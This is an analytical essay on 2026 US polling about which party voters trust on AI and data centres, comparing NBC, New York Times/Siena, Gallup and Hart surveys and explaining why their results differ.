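In September, voters were almost evenly split over which party would handle AI better. In a New York Times/Siena poll, 42% trusted Republicans more and 40% trusted Democrats more, a gap within the margin of error. Rothschild (2026), in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, points out that Democrats led on every other issue in the poll, including immigration and the economy, which made AI the Republicans' best issue. The poll came out the day after the president called fears of AI a hoax, too soon to measure the effect of his remark.

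Voters differed widely by age, which the overall figure doesn't show. Republicans led by 15 points among voters aged 45 to 64 but trailed by 32 among those under 30. They led by 14 points among men and trailed by six among women.

After the election, however, a Hart Research poll found that voters in battleground areas preferred Democrats by 21 points on AI data centres, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). The difference between the two polls does not show that Democrats gained 23 points in two months, because the later poll was about data centres, covered only battleground voters and came from Climate Power, a campaign group that wants politicians to oppose data centres.

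NBC's exit poll that week found that voters preferred Democrats on every issue except immigration (Knox, 2026, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all*). Some of the 21 points must reflect this general preference. Part of the rest may be real, because Democratic candidates had spent the autumn campaigning against data centres while Trump defended the industry. A pollster would have to repeat the September question in a calmer month to separate the two.

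### How much AI affected votes

In the NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Supporters of regulation quote this figure often. Their opponents prefer a New York Times/Siena survey in which AI and data centres came 19th among issues, which The Blaze (2026) cites from Adam Kovacevich of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress. The two results are compatible, because the pollsters asked different things:

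| What voters had to do | Poll | Result for AI and data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the issue by itself | NBC exit poll | 56% said crucial or major |
| Rate or rank it against others | New York Times/Siena | 19th |
| Rate or rank it against others | Gallup | 10th of 11, ahead of climate change |
| Name one most important issue | New York Times/Siena, October | Under 1% |

The Cato Institute notes that AI came last in several of NBC's polls, behind issues such as the cost of living and corruption, even though more than half of voters called it important. A voter who rates each issue separately can call all of them major. When voters had to choose a top concern in CNN's exit poll, 39% named the economy and 32% named the state of democracy.

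In NBC's figures for Ohio, Texas and Mississippi, voters who called AI a crucial or major factor were more likely than others to support the Democratic candidate for Congress. CBS News found that most people nationally who opposed a local data centre voted for Democrats, but that Republicans who opposed one still voted overwhelmingly for Republicans. In some places their concern led them to vote against a data centre, but it did not lead them to change parties.

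The link between AI and Democratic votes has at least three possible explanations. Some voters may have chosen Democrats because of AI. Others may have chosen them because of prices or Trump, then agreed with a pollster that AI was another reason. Younger voters are both more Democratic and more distrustful of Republicans on AI, so age could account for part of the link. Exit polls cannot distinguish between these possibilities because voters are interviewed after they have chosen.

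Kovacevich argues that opposing the industry did not help Democrats. He says that Democratic candidates for governor who supported bans on data centres did worse than those who did not, and that nearly all the Democrats he considers friendly to innovation won. This comparison has the same weakness as the populists' perfect record, because candidates who do not support a ban may run in different kinds of states, and Democrats of nearly every kind won in 2026. Kovacevich also has an interest in the argument, since he represents companies that want politicians to accept it.

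Exit polls also cannot show whether a party label changes what people think of AI rules. A researcher would have to describe the same rule to randomly chosen groups, telling one that Democrats support it, another that Republicans do, and a third nothing about its supporters. If Republicans who heard about Democratic support liked the rule much less than Republicans who heard nothing, the label would have done the damage that advocates of neutrality fear. The same design could test the name "effective altruism". That name would probably affect the general public less than a party label, since few people in surveys after FTX collapsed had heard of the movement, but the administration's attacks may have made it better known.

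*Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) quotes the progressive Greg Casar, who wants the new House majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires", and Senator Ed Markey, who promises to send tech companies a large number of subpoenas. If these become the main Democratic messages, Republican voters may begin to see AI regulation as an attack on their side.

Republicans may also change their position on AI. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, told Miller and colleagues that the party's promise to beat China at AI "did not resonate at all in places that it really needed to". Carson expects that by 2028 voters will force candidates of both parties to be critical of technology companies. Until then, Democrats will need some Republican votes to get an AI law through the Senate.
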